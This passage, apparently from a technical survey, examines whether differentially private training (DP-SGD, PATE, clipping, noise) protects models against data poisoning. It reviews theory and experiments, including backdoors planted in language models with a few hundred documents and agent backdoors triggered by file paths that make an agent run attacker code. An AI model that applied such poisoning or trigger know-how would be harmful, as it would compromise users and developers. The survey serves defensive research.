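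The condition on δ is harder to meet. Keeping the failure probability under 1% in the same setting requires δ to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸, while the usual advice is only to keep δ well below 1/n. Georgiev and Hopkins therefore work mainly with δ = 0.

Running a private algorithm many times and taking the most typical answer does not increase the number of changes that the argument covers, which is about ln(1/β)/ε. Programmers usually make unreliable randomized algorithms reliable this way, but here every run uses more of the privacy budget. Ten runs might multiply ln(1/β) by ten, but they also multiply ε by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

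Private algorithms for the same task can therefore differ greatly in how robust they are. Georgiev and Hopkins compare algorithms that estimate a long list of averages when only s of them differ from zero. Ignoring shared factors, a fast algorithm needs about s² × ln(1/β) records and a slower one needs about s² + ln(1/β). For an algorithm to withstand corruption of a fixed fraction of the data, ln(1/β) must grow in proportion to the number of records. Raising ln(1/β) to s² only doubles the data the slower algorithm needs, but it multiplies the data the fast one needs by s², which is 10,000 when s = 100. The theorem therefore never guarantees that the fast algorithm can withstand corruption of more than a tiny fraction of its data.

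The argument also turns impossibility results about robustness into impossibility results about privacy. One example is testing whether d measurements are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, or depart from this by a set amount. The test needs a number of records proportional to d when the data is clean and normally distributed, and proportional to d² when an adversary controls a constant fraction of the data. Georgiev and Hopkins conclude that a private test with an exponentially small failure probability also needs about d² records, even without an attack. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) uses the same link to predict how much data fast private algorithms need, and still has to assume an exponentially small δ.

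### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently present a general method for the opposite conversion, from a robust estimator to a private one. The method scores each possible answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to produce that answer or one very close to it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score/2).

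The choice is private because changing one record changes every score by at most 1. The weight of any answer and the total of all the weights each change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of choosing that answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The choice is accurate because the estimator is robust. Answers far from the truth require many changes, so their weights are tiny.

For the median of 10,000 records, with ε = 1 and 100 possible answers, the answer closest to the actual median has a score of 0 and a weight of 1. An answer that requires 28 changes has a weight of e⁻¹⁴, less than one in a million. Even if the other 99 answers all had that weight, the chance of picking any of them would be below one in 10,000. The method therefore almost always returns a value within 0.3 percentage points of the 50th percentile, apart from rounding.

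In higher dimensions there are far more wrong answers, and their combined weight can overwhelm that of the right ones. Asi and colleagues prove that the conversion works if the robust estimator can tolerate

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\,\ln\!\left(\frac{R}{\alpha_0}+1\right)+\ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

changed records, where d is the number of quantities to estimate, R the size of the range of possible answers and α₀ the precision of the search. With ε = 1, R/α₀ = 100 and β = 1/10,000, this comes to 28 records for one quantity and about 940 for a hundred. For a thousand quantities it is over 9,200, which is useless with 10,000 records, since no estimator can give a meaningful guarantee once an adversary controls half of its data.

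Estimating the mean of d-dimensional normal data to within α takes about d/α² records without privacy. Hopkins and colleagues show that privacy adds about d/(αε), plus a term for the size of the range, and that no method with δ = 0 can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Privacy therefore adds relatively few records when ε is larger than α and many when ε is much smaller. A simpler method from the University of Washington's *Lecture 16* (2025), which discards extreme records and adds Laplace noise to the average, needs about d^(3/2)/(αε) additional records, a hundred times as many when d is 10,000.

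The range must be finite if δ = 0. With a positive δ, Hopkins and colleagues can remove this condition by letting the method return no answer on bad data, as Dwork and Lei's method does. The scores are still hard to compute, because a direct search would have to check every way of altering the dataset. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient substitutes for the scores when estimating the mean and covariance of normally distributed data, but the general method has no efficient version.

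### How close the equivalence is

Together, the two conversions suggest that privacy and robustness are nearly the same requirement for simple problems. For estimating a single number within a bounded range, Asi and colleagues state that the smallest error a private estimator can guarantee is within a constant factor of the smallest error possible when an adversary controls a fraction of about log(n)/(nε) of the data. With n = 10,000 records and ε = 1, that fraction is about 0.09%, or 9 records. For estimating d numbers, the two errors may differ by a further factor of about d.

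The figure of 9 is only an order of magnitude, as converting a robust estimator to a private one and back shows. In the example above, a robust estimator had to tolerate 28 changed records to yield a private one, and the theorem guarantees that the private one fails with probability at most 2 in 10,000. Given that probability, the argument of Georgiev and Hopkins limits the failure probability to at most 60% at 8 changed records and gives no limit at 9. The private estimator may well tolerate more changed records, but the proofs do not show it.

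Constant factors like these can matter a great deal. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, when telling two distributions apart, a tiny increase in the contaminated fraction can sharply raise the number of records a robust test needs. A test designed for slightly too little contamination can end up no better than guessing. For private tests, a small change in ε changes the number of records needed only slightly. The equivalence between private and robust tests is consistent with both results because it holds only up to constant factors in the contamination. Differential privacy also has the practical advantage that nobody has to guess the number of bad records in advance, since its guarantee weakens by a known factor with each changed record.

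All of these fractions are small for robust statistics, which usually aims to withstand a constant share of bad data, such as 1% or 10%, however large the dataset. A private estimator withstands that much bad data only if it has the extreme reliability described earlier.

### Ordinary records also need privacy

A robust estimator without added noise may provide no privacy. For example, the median of an odd number of salaries is somebody's exact salary. Robust methods limit the damage outliers can do, while a private method must also hide ordinary records.

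The usual definition of robustness measures how far an estimate is from the truth, not how far one record can move it. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the median of normal data. Leaving out constants, the standard guarantee for 10,000 records with standard deviation 1 allows one changed record to move the median by 0.01, but the change actually moves it by only about 0.0001.

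In high dimensions, even harmless changes to the data noticeably move an estimate. Iverson and colleagues prove that for any estimator of a d-dimensional normal mean with near-optimal accuracy, changing a fraction η of the n records can move the estimate by at least about η + √(ηd/n). The square-root term arises even if the adversary only replaces randomly chosen records with fresh, legitimate ones. When one record in 10,000 changes and d = 1,000, that term is about 0.003, roughly thirty times η. Removing outliers cannot eliminate it, so a private method has to add enough noise to hide it.

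### Why the theorems do not carry over to neural networks

These proofs assume that the clean data follow a distribution of a known type and that there is a true value to estimate. Nobody knows what type of distribution web text follows, and a language model has no single correct set of parameters. Very different parameters can produce nearly the same behavior, so the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor measure of error.

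Success also means something different for a network. An estimate of a mean is a single answer, and the adversary fails if that answer is close to the truth. A network gives a separate answer for each input, so it can be accurate on average and still contain a backdoor. If failure is defined as a particular trigger working, the argument of Georgiev and Hopkins gives only the bound for arbitrary learners. To extend that bound to 100 records at ε = 1, a developer would need to know that the trigger works on a clean model with a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁴, which no feasible number of training runs could establish.

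The conversion from robust to private is no more practical. If VaultGemma's billion parameters were the quantities to estimate, with ε = 1 and the same precision as before, the formula would require training to tolerate about 9.2 billion altered sequences out of the roughly 12.7 billion in the full dataset. Scoring even one candidate model would also require finding the smallest change to the data that makes training produce that model.

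Private training does share a technique, clipping, with robust statistics. As Vallinayagam and colleagues recount, Peter Huber proved in 1965 that the best way to tell two distributions apart under contamination is to clip the evidence from each record at an upper and a lower threshold. DP-SGD similarly clips each record's gradient. But setting Huber's thresholds requires knowing both distributions and the contaminated fraction, and a developer choosing a clipping limit for a neural network doesn't know the distribution of clean gradients or how many records an attacker has altered.

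## Experiments with poisoned data on small models

Because the existing proofs offer little guidance on neural networks, researchers have also tested privately trained models by attacking them. Some recommended private training as a general defense against poisoning, while others found that it made models more vulnerable. Their conclusions differed partly because they compared private models with different baselines. They also disagreed about whether clipping or noise provides the protection.

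### Attacks on private linear models

Ma and colleagues tested their theorem on logistic regression, which sorts records into two classes using a weighted sum of their features, and on ridge regression, which predicts a number from a similar sum. These models are simple enough to make private without DP-SGD, using methods that don't clip gradients. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimizes, while output perturbation adds noise to the model's weights after normal training.

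The attack selected the records with the most influence on its goal, then adjusted them step by step to lower the expected attack cost. In one test, on 317 artificial records at ε = 0.1, the goal was to pull the model's two weights toward chosen values. An attacker who could alter every record got the cost down to 1.20, but one who altered only 10 records got no lower than 3.43. The cost fell as the number of altered records rose from 20 to 100. This fits the theorem, under which altering 10 records at ε = 0.1 can cut the cost by a factor of at most 2.7, and altering 100 by at most 22,000.

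Another test, also at ε = 0.1, used the records of 310 orthopedic patients. The attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with spinal abnormalities as normal. Altering at most 100 records made the model lean toward the wrong diagnosis for them. In a test on wine ratings at ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 records moved the predicted quality of the worst wine toward the top of the scale.

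The attacks used a large share of the data, and in further tests they became easier as ε rose. But Ma and colleagues did not attack non-private models for comparison, so their experiments cannot show whether private training helped.

### Clipping and noise tested separately

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned records in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, tended to produce longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. DP-SGD shortens long gradients and adds noise that alters their direction, so the researchers tested it as a defense, regardless of how much privacy it provided. They varied the clipping limit and the noise multiplier separately.

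The mildest attack added randomly mislabeled pictures to the training data of a model that distinguished dresses from coats. The added pictures numbered up to 40% of the clean training set. An ordinary model lost 2.8% of its accuracy. Clipping alone, at a limit of 4, reduced the loss to 1.1%, but adding noise increased it. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack, in which the ordinary model lost 17.8% of its accuracy and a model with a clipping limit of 2 lost 21.7%. That attack added 4,320 pictures, of which 3,970 were copies of a single coat. Hong and colleagues call it unrealistic, and removing duplicates would have eliminated most of the added pictures.

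They also tested an attack that aims to get one chosen input misclassified. The attacker adds a single correctly labeled record, altered so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of the chosen input. The developer then trains an existing model further on the data. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate on logistic regression from 47% to 9%, with less than a 10% loss of accuracy. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, clipping alone cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave about the same success rate, and the network lost only 15% of its accuracy.

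Clipping was much less effective once the attacker could add more records. On Purchase-100, a tighter clipping limit raised the average number of records needed from about 1 to about 5, but the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time. Hong and colleagues explain that several poisoned records can fall into the same batch and push the model in the same direction, each as far as the clipping limit allows. Enough noise masks this combined push. A noise multiplier of 0.4 cut the success rate to 7%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy, which made the defense impractical.

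Much of the protection in these experiments came without a privacy guarantee. Clipping gradients without adding noise gives no finite ε. Hong and colleagues started with an ordinary Purchase-100 model and used DP-SGD only for further training, with a noise multiplier of 0.01. Typical noise was therefore a hundredth of the largest contribution one record could make, yet the single-record attack's success rate still fell from 47% to 18%.

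They also did the reverse, training the original model with DP-SGD and then training it further on poisoned data without clipping or noise. The attack's success rate was 17%. The guarantee from the first stage covered only the clean records used there, so it cannot explain why a poisoned record added later had less effect. DP-SGD must have changed the model in some other way that made it harder to poison.

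### Five mislabeled copies

Oprea and Jagielski suspected that such results came from clipping rather than differential privacy. To test privacy without clipping, they used logistic regression with objective perturbation. This method approaches ordinary logistic regression as ε grows, so comparing the two isolates the effect of privacy.

They used artificial two-dimensional data and pictures of handwritten threes and fives from MNIST. For each of 100 test records, they replaced five training records with copies of the test record carrying the wrong label. They attacked one target at a time and averaged over 100 training runs. Their measure of vulnerability is

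$$V=\frac{L(\text{private, poisoned})-L(\text{ordinary, clean})}{L(\text{ordinary, poisoned})-L(\text{ordinary, clean})},$$

where L is the model's average loss on the target, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct label. A defense that completely undoes the attack has V = 0. An undefended model has V = 1, and a higher value means that the defense has left the target worse off than no defense at all.

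| Data | ε | Accuracy of private model | Median V | Middle half of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 97.5% | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Artificial | 1 | 95.7% | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Artificial | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.3 | 3.8 to 5.3 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 | 7.1 to 42 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 | 9.1 to 58 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 | 10 to 88 |

The ordinary models were 100% accurate on clean data. Stronger privacy worsened the results on both datasets. Oprea and Jagielski also measured what they call friendly fire, the harm a defense does without an attack. For the median MNIST target, private training on clean data raised the loss by more than 0.1 in 19% of runs at ε = 2 and in 37% at ε = 0.5.

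V includes the private model's higher loss without poison as well as the loss that poison adds, so a median of 27 does not mean that poison moved the private model 27 times as far as the ordinary one. Suppose that five mislabeled copies raise an ordinary model's loss on an image from 0.02 to 0.05, and a private model's loss from 0.31 to 0.32. Poison has moved the private model only a third as far, yet V = (0.32 − 0.02)/(0.05 − 0.02) = 10, almost entirely because the private model's loss was already high. V is especially large when the attack on the ordinary model is weak, which is likely when only five records among thousands are poisoned. V also measures loss rather than wrong answers. All four models in this example would still label the image correctly, because even a loss of 0.32 corresponds to a probability of about 73% for the right label.

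The example also shows why these results do not contradict those of Ma and colleagues. Their theorem concerns only the two private models (0.32 and 0.31), while Oprea and Jagielski use ordinary models as the baseline. The theorem is still useful to a developer who must train privately anyway, perhaps for legal reasons. A developer considering private training only as a defense would do best to look at the two parts of V separately, because the loss on clean data is easy to measure in advance, unlike the effect of an attack.

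Oprea and Jagielski found that private models were least accurate on the records that were easiest to poison, which are the ones that most need protection. For each target, they measured how much a single poisoned record raised the ordinary model's loss and how often private models trained without poison classified the target correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the artificial data at ε = 0.5 and −0.83 on MNIST at ε = 1 (with the rise in loss on a logarithmic scale). This is likely because few training records resemble these targets, so one poisoned record or a little noise can change the model's answer.

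They then tested clipping without noise on MNIST, with 20 targets and 25 training runs for each setting.

| Clipping limit | Accuracy (95.7% without clipping) | Median V | Targets on which clipping beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |

Clipping looks better than objective perturbation, which was worse than ordinary training throughout, but the evidence that it protects against this attack is weak. The three percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 10 of the 20 targets, and if clipping made no difference on average, chance alone would give a number between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. The unclipped model here was also less accurate than the ordinary model in the first experiment, so the values of V in the two tables are not on quite the same scale. The results are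 stronger evidence that moderate clipping does little harm than that it protects against the attack.

### Poisoning as a way to measure privacy

Clipping can also look more protective than it is if the attack is not designed to withstand it. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) noticed this in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, where they used poisoning to measure how much privacy DP-SGD actually loses. The proved ε is an upper bound on this loss, and a successful attack gives a lower bound, because a method with a very small ε could not produce visibly different models after a few records changed.

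To measure this, they trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on the same data with k poisoned records, then applied a test for the backdoor to each model. Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on poisoned data tests positive, and p₀ the probability for clean data. If δ is negligible, group privacy requires p₁ ≤ e^(kε) p₀, so

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

For example, if four poisoned records raise the share of positive tests from 10% to 60%, ε must be at least (ln 6)/4, or about 0.45. Jagielski and colleagues allowed for sampling error, so each lower limit holds with 99% confidence. With 500 models of each kind, the highest lower limit they could get was 4.54, even if the test never made a mistake.

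The usual backdoor for images, a small white square in the corner, never gave a lower limit on ε above 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST. This was true even with clipping and no noise, when the true ε has no finite limit. A test using only this attack would have suggested that clipping alone provides excellent privacy.

They therefore designed a backdoor that works despite clipping. Ordinary backdoors rely on large gradients, which clipping shortens. The new attack uses a poisoned input that lies in a direction along which the clean data vary very little. Even a short gradient in that direction stands out, because clean records seldom move the model that way. On Fashion-MNIST, the lower limits from this attack were on average almost four times as high as those from the white square.

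The table gives measured lower bounds on ε for a small network trained to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. The results separate the effects of clipping, noise and starting weights. Each run in the first three columns of measurements started from new random weights, as is usual, while all runs in the last column started from the same weights.

| Proved ε | Clipping limit 0.5 | Clipping limit 1 | Clipping limit 2 | Clipping limit 1, same starting weights |
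|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| No limit (no noise) | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 4.54 |

With the tightest clipping, the attack did about as badly against a model trained without noise as against one with a proved ε of 1, because the clipped effect of the poisoned data was small compared with the differences between models that started from different random weights. When every run started from the same weights, those differences disappeared, and without noise the attack was detectable every time. All these models had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would not have seen any difference between them.

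Noise mattered much more on Purchase-100, where training took 100 passes over the data and the starting weights had less effect. With a clipping limit of 1, the measured lower bound on ε was 3.08 without noise and 0.77 with enough noise for a proved ε of 16. So neither clipping nor noise explains the protection in every case. The formal guarantee depends on the noise multiplier and does not account for a tight clipping limit or random starting weights, although both can hide a poisoned record in practice.

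A better attack may give a higher measurement, so a low one does not establish that a model is safe. For a neural network on Purchase-100 with a proved ε of 4, Jagielski and colleagues measured an ε of at least 0.46, while an earlier method based on membership inference had found only 0.04. The true value lies between 0.46 and 4. Even if a better proof lowered the certified ε to 0.46, the theorem of Ma and colleagues would raise the minimum number of poisoned records needed to cut the attack cost a hundredfold only from 2 to 11.

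### DP-SGD, PATE and label-only privacy against backdoors

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, compared several private training methods against the same backdoor. They put a four-by-four-pixel patch in the corner of half the training images of one class and relabeled these images as another class, which affected 2,500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they used an image network already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final classifier. For MNIST, they trained a small network from scratch. Without a defense, the CIFAR-10 model was 91.2% accurate and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time, while on MNIST the attack always succeeded.

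The experiments covered PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) as well as DP-SGD. PATE splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on labels for a second set of unlabeled images, which the developer assumes to be public, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Noise in the votes makes the student private with respect to the teachers' data. The version in these experiments also discards any image on which too few teachers agree.

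They also tested two methods with label-only privacy, a weaker guarantee that treats the images as public and limits only the effect of changing a record's label. LP-2ST trains in two stages and replaces some labels at random. In the second stage, it picks the replacements from the classes that the first-stage model rates most likely. ALIBI adds noise to every label, then uses Bayesian statistics during training to estimate the original label. Protecting labels makes sense here because the backdoors tested depend on wrong labels. The guarantee does not protect against an attacker who alters images but leaves their labels correct, as in the single-record attack that Hong and colleagues tested.

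PATE without noise gave the best combination of accuracy and resistance to the backdoor, although it has no privacy guarantee. The experiment used 200 teachers, with 10,000 images set aside for the student. If the split is random, each teacher gets about 200 images, of which about ten carry the trigger. Almost every teacher therefore trains on some poison, so certificates that require most parts of the data to be clean do not apply. More teachers made the attack less successful, probably because a teacher with so few triggered images learns the trigger unreliably, and the threshold then removes images on which the teachers disagree.

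On CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues also looked for the largest ε at which the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time when only 10% of the class (about 500 images) carried the trigger.

| Method | Largest ε | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 seconds |
| PATE | no guarantee | 85.0% | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.5% | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

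DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor in this experiment while reducing accuracy by less than three percentage points. The group privacy guarantee cannot explain this, because for 500 records at ε = 2 it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^1000. The protection must come from how DP-SGD affects this particular attack on this model, so it might be less effective against another attack with 500 records.

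The result also depended heavily on training settings. More noise lowered both accuracy and attack success, but how quickly they fell depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. With a small step size and heavy noise, the attack sometimes did better under tight clipping than under looser clipping. Razmi and colleagues suggest that, in these settings, the model could learn the simple, repeated trigger more easily than the varied shapes of real objects. They varied the clipping limit only with a noise multiplier of 5.6, so these tests did not measure the effect of clipping alone.

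### Attackers who expect the defense

Most of these experiments used attacks designed for ordinary training. A real attacker may know or guess that a developer trains with differential privacy, and an attack adapted to the defense can succeed much more often. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a different defense, which blends four training images and their labels into one. A strong poisoning attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 5% of the time against this blending, and 55% of the time when the attacker prepared the poison with the blending in mind.

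*Witches' Brew* (2020) introduced an attack that makes small changes to correctly labeled images so that training on them pushes the model in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. The paper reports a success rate of about 90% against an ordinary ResNet-18 when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images carry these changes. The altered images are hard to filter out because they look clean. Adding enough noise to the gradients to bring the success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. When Borgnia and colleagues added a small amount of noise, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

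Both papers call this defense differentially private training, but it clips the combined gradient of each batch rather than the gradient of each record. One poisoned record could still dominate its batch, so the experiments provide evidence about gradient noise but little about proper DP-SGD. Clipping each record's gradient might have stopped the attack with less loss of accuracy. But the good results of Hong and colleagues and of Razmi and colleagues do not show that DP-SGD would withstand this kind of attack.

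All these models are small by current standards, and several are linear or consist of a trained final layer on a fixed network. A larger network can memorize more individual records, which might make it easier to poison, but private training might also change it more. In the most direct recent test, reported by Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) in *Amulet*, DP-SGD blocked a backdoor planted in a language model with few records but not one planted with many. Work on image classifiers has turned toward certificates, including those in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and those of Rose and Oprea. These certificates cover far smaller triggers than the patches in this section's experiments.

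## Experiments with backdoors in language models

Language models learn mostly from web text, which anyone can publish, so an attacker can poison a model by publishing documents that its developer later collects. Whether private training can help depends on how many documents the attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

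### A few hundred documents

Souly and colleagues wrote poisoned documents that began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, with no clear effect on the attack. They also fine-tuned an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The success of the attack again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

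An absolute count is also the natural measure for differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record. If a backdoor needed 0.1% of the data, the number of poisoned records would grow with the dataset and the group bound would weaken. For VaultGemma, 0.1% would be about 12.7 million sequences. If the attacker needs a fixed number of records, a larger dataset doesn't weaken the bound and can even strengthen it, because each record enters a smaller share of the batches and the same noise gives a smaller ε.

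But 250 documents are still far too many for the group bound to limit the attack. They averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, enough to fill about 410 of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences. They would probably touch around 660, because few documents start exactly where a sequence does. At VaultGemma's privacy budget, if an attack never succeeds on clean data, the bound caps its chance of success at 46% with 12 poisoned sequences and gives no limit with 13. If the attacker's goal would come about by chance in one training run in a million, keeping its probability below 1% with 410 poisoned sequences would require an ε of about 0.02, a hundredth of VaultGemma's, and a far smaller δ.

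Tighter privacy accounting may give a meaningful guarantee against 13 poisoned sequences, but not against 410. If VaultGemma's training used the full dataset, 410 sequences would have appeared in its batches about 1,700 times in total over 100,000 steps. If every appearance pushed the model in the same direction as far as clipping allows, together they would move it by 1,700 clipping lengths. The accumulated noise in that direction would typically be about 190 clipping lengths. Real documents do not all push in exactly the same direction, and private training might well stop the attack in practice, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. Souly and colleagues used only ordinary training, so their experiments don't show whether private training would stop the attack.

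Gibberish may also be an unusually easy behavior to plant. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make an agent (a model that uses software tools) issue a hidden tool call. In 161 fine-tuning runs on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. From about 1,000 examples, it commonly did.

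Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run the attacker's program. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens of training text, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of triggered prompts in the finished four-billion-parameter agent, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. With poison at 0.1% of the data (roughly 500,000 documents), success with the same kind of trigger averaged 10.5%. An easier trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", reached 92.7%. The backdoors were more effective in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 13.1%. These backdoors survived three further stages of training on clean data, whereas those of Souly and colleagues did not survive later training.

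### DP-SGD against a backdoor in a fine-tuned model

In the 2026 version of *Amulet*, Waheed and colleagues tested DP-SGD on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to label movie-review sentences as positive or negative, using 67,349 training sentences from the standard SST-2 dataset. They trained only a small set of added weights and a final classifier. They poisoned a sentence by inserting the meaningless token "cf" at a random position and giving the sentence the label the attacker wanted.

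They compared DP-SGD with ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place to another language model. The filter cleaned both the training data and the test inputs. The table gives average attack success rates over five runs. (The filter's runs had their own undefended baseline, with very similar results.)

| Poisoned records | No defense | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
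| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records, halved the success of one planted with 673, and had almost no effect on one planted with 3,367. Testing only one of these counts would have been misleading about how well the defense works.

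Without poison or a defense, the model was 95.8% accurate. Private training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points, about as much as the filter did, while training at ε = 1 lowered it by 5.4 to 7.6 points. For this attack, the weaker guarantee gave the better trade-off between accuracy and protection. The filter was even better against large amounts of poison because it removed the trigger from every test input, which made the number of poisoned records irrelevant.

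The differences between the small percentages mean little. An ordinary error counts as a successful attack if the model gives a triggered sentence the attacker's label, and the filter's remaining 8% are almost certainly such errors. The private models at ε = 1 were wrong on about 10% of normal test sentences, yet gave only 2% of triggered ones the attacker's label at 67 records. They probably leaned toward the other label, which would lower the attack success rate whether or not they had learned anything about the trigger. Waheed and colleagues do not report the attack success rate of a private model trained on clean data, which would have shown the size of this effect. This lean could explain the gap between 2% and 8%, but hardly the fall from 98.9%.

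### The guarantee does not explain the protection

Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to the group bound, under which protection should be strong for a few records and weaken as their number grows. The bound does weaken in this way, but it is too loose to account for the size of the effect. For 67 records at ε = 1, it allows the probability of an outcome to increase by a factor of e^67, or about 10²⁹. At ε = 8 the factor is about 10²³³. Even if training on clean data produced a model that gave a triggered sentence the attacker's label only once in a billion runs, the bound would still permit an attack that always works.

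The δ term weakens the group bound further. The paper does not state δ, but with a typical value of 10⁻⁶ the bound stops guaranteeing anything at 15 records for ε = 1 and at 3 records for ε = 8, even for outcomes that never occur on clean data. Gaussian accounting doesn't help enough either, because with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, 67 records could still shift the bell curve by about 18 standard deviations.

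The results at the two privacy budgets also suggest another cause. For a single record, the factor allowed at ε = 8 is about 1,100 times that at ε = 1, but the protection was nearly the same. At 673 records, the difference between 50.2% and 54.7% is about as large as the standard error of each figure. Something that DP-SGD does to the gradients must have stopped the backdoor, as in the experiments on small image models.

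The study doesn't show which part of DP-SGD was responsible, because Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping without noise and report neither the clipping limit nor the noise multiplier. Clipping may have helped by reducing the outsized influence that mislabeled records have in ordinary training. Once a model classifies most clean sentences correctly, their gradients become small, while a poisoned sentence keeps producing large ones until the model learns the trigger. With a tight clipping limit, a poisoned sentence can't affect an update much more than a clean one.

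If this explanation is correct, the protection may depend on the share of poisoned records in each batch and not on their number. This experiment increased both together because the training set size was fixed, with 67 records making up 0.1% of the data and 3,367 making up 5%. The distinction would matter a great deal for pretraining. In VaultGemma's full dataset, 410 poisoned sequences would be about 3 in every 100 million. DP-SGD might suppress them easily if their share is what matters, but perhaps not at all if their number is.

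### Attackers who change the trigger or the goal

Waheed and colleagues did not try an attack adapted to DP-SGD. The simplest adaptation is to add more records, and their results show that this works. An attacker might also choose a trigger that increases the effect of each clipped gradient, as in the backdoors designed to audit private image models.

The filter, however, works because "cf" looks out of place. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers look normal on a computer and may appear in a user's own request, and deleting them would often make the request useless. Filtering the training data can be equally difficult. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts although neither appeared in the training data, using optimized poison that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Neither study tested DP-SGD,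 which has an advantage against such attacks because it does not need to recognize the poison.

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) used poisoning to make a model memorize other people's secrets. DP-SGD stopped the model from reciting a secret, but they then got around this defense by comparing the model's errors on possible values to identify the secret.

### Clipping and noise in older text classifiers

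The earliest experiments on text separated the effect of clipping from that of noise. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, placed a trigger, the phrase "differential privacy", at the start of 25 to 500 training texts and mislabeled those texts. They attacked three kinds of classifier, the largest being BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. To exclude ordinary errors from the success rates, they subtracted the rate at which each model gave the same texts the attacker's label without the trigger.

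Clipping alone could be very effective, but only below a sharp threshold. In one test, a small convolutional network sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, with 500 poisoned entries among 560,000. Raising the clipping limit from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ increased the attack's success rate from 0.2% to 98.8%, while accuracy stayed practically the same, at about 98.5%. Noise had a similar threshold. For BERT on the same data, raising the noise multiplier from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the attack's success rate from 99.2% to zero without any loss of accuracy.

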